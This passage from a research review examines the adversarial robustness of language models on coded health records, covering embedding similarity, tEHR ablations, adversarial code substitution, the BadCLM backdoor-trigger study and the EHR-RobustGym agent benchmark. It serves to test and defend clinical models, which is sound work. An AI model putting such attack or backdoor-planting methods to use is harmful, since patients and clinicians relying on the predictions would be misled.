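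Sibling codes' own embeddings can still differ a lot, so this does not make the codes interchangeable. In the second method, which learns embeddings from a graph of codes, the hierarchy raised the average cosine similarity between codes with the same first two characters from 0.286 to 0.357, which is still an angle of about 69 degrees. Similarity also rose from 0.267 to 0.344 for codes that shared only a chapter, so the hierarchy made codes within a chapter more similar overall without separating closely related codes from distantly related ones.

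The gain also varied between chapters. Average similarity among injury codes rose only from 0.05 to 0.10, so the codes for two fractures might still be almost unrelated. Thukral and colleagues did not test attacks, and fine-tuning could change these similarities. A direct test would apply the same sibling swaps to versions of a model with and without the hierarchy.

In text models, the similarity between two codes may depend more on wording than on medical meaning. The official names of 250.00 (type 2 diabetes) and 250.01 (type 1 diabetes) share most of their words, although the diseases are different. A coder might use either "chronic airway obstruction" or "other chronic bronchitis" for the same patient, but these names share only one word. A good language model may have learned these relationships, but a tester should check such pairs individually.

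The experiments with tEHR show that its accuracy depends on the descriptions. These are ROC AUC values for two of its four tasks:

| Input | Death in intensive care | Hospital readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.887 | 0.775 |
| New code tokens in Mistral-7B | 0.772 | 0.766 |
| Meaningless identifiers as text | 0.766 | 0.736 |
| Descriptions shuffled within categories | 0.791 | 0.728 |
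| No measured values | 0.851 | 0.752 |
| No elapsed times | 0.887 | 0.772 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that word meanings improve Mistral-7B's predictions. But a smaller transformer trained on ordinary code tokens scored 0.866 for deaths in intensive care, so the missing words cannot explain all of Mistral-7B's fall to 0.772. Mistral-7B may have had too little training to learn thousands of new embeddings. Removing the words also made little difference to its predictions of hospital readmission.

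It is unclear whether the model was retrained on the identifiers and the shuffled descriptions. If it was, the results show how much useful information the words carry. Otherwise, they show how a trained model responds to altered text, which is closer to an attack. The changes affected every description, so the results do not show what five well-chosen replacements would do.

### Using a pretrained model to propose edits

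A pretrained record model could generate its own test cases, much as DILMA uses a masked language model. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) did this for ordinary text. It finds the words that most affect a fine-tuned BERT classifier, then chooses replacements from the original BERT's most probable predictions for those positions. By analogy, a masked record model such as BEHRT could propose replacement diagnosis codes, though no one appears to have tested this.

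Models trained to predict the next entry are less convenient because they use only the entries before a given place, so they might propose a code that conflicts with a later visit. The tester could catch this by scoring the whole record after each replacement. A text model would also need to score complete descriptions, since tokens sampled one at a time may not form a valid description.

As with DILMA, a separately trained model should check the proposed edits, because a target model and a proposal model that share pretraining may make the same mistakes.

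### Evidence from altered inputs

In the nearest experiment on damaged records, *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (2025) randomly corrupted 5% to 20% of the structured data given to a pretrained language model that also reads clinical notes. The model still outperformed the others on three tasks, but the notes were left intact and may have supplied the lost information. Random changes also tend to do much less harm than deliberately chosen ones, as Ye and colleagues found with smaller models.

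Hegselmann and colleagues removed whole categories of codes, such as all diagnoses or all drugs, from the text given to Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Average performance changed little, but laboratory predictions depended heavily on laboratory results. This suggests that different parts of a record often carry the same information, so deleting one code may have little effect on predictions. These tests do not show how the model would respond to a false code that contradicts the others.

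*BadCLM* (2024) studied deliberate manipulation of training data. It fine-tuned four clinical language models on MIMIC-III notes, some of which contained a hidden trigger. The models behaved normally on clean notes and failed when the trigger appeared. A hospital that downloads a pretrained record model may face a similar risk because it cannot inspect the training data, but *BadCLM* did not test coded records.

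A newer benchmark, *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tests agents, which are language models that query a records database and work through the results. It contains 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV. Each pair has a "clean" question that the database can answer and a "noise" question that changes one condition so that the records no longer support an answer. For a noise question, the agent must return nothing and show why. For example, a noise question may ask for the first insulin dose after a high potassium result when the patient received insulin only before it.

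In tests by Qiao and colleagues, seven large models succeeded on an average of 62.2% of clean questions and 37.9% of noise questions. The best on both, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 83.4% and 58.4%. These are serious failures for a tool that answers doctors' questions, but they don't show how the models handle altered records, because the researchers changed the questions and not the database. Testing that would require keeping the question fixed and changing an entry in the database.

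Training on both kinds of question greatly helped smaller models. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 12.1% to 70.4% on clean questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on noise questions. This suggests agents can learn to check for missing evidence, though a false entry would supply the evidence they look for.

### Carrying over results from small models

The black-box searches in Ye et al. and Nayebi Kerdabadi et al. need only a model's output, so they can run on either design. CASCADA would probably need a more accurate distance model, because an average error of 15% of a record's length is 74 codes on a full CLMBR-T input.

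The old attack rankings and the architecture differences found in 2021 are a weak guide because both already varied between datasets. A hospital would have to attack its own model and repeat the test after any change to the vocabulary, text format or fine-tuning.

Detectors may transfer badly too. Burkhart and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on their model's vectors for MIMIC-IV patients. It flagged 8.7% of new MIMIC-IV stays, but 48% of stays at the University of Chicago, where nobody had altered the records. Among the MIMIC-IV patients, 10.7% of those flagged died in hospital, compared with 1.4% of the others. A hospital that used this detector to block suspicious records would therefore withhold predictions disproportionately from patients at higher risk of dying.
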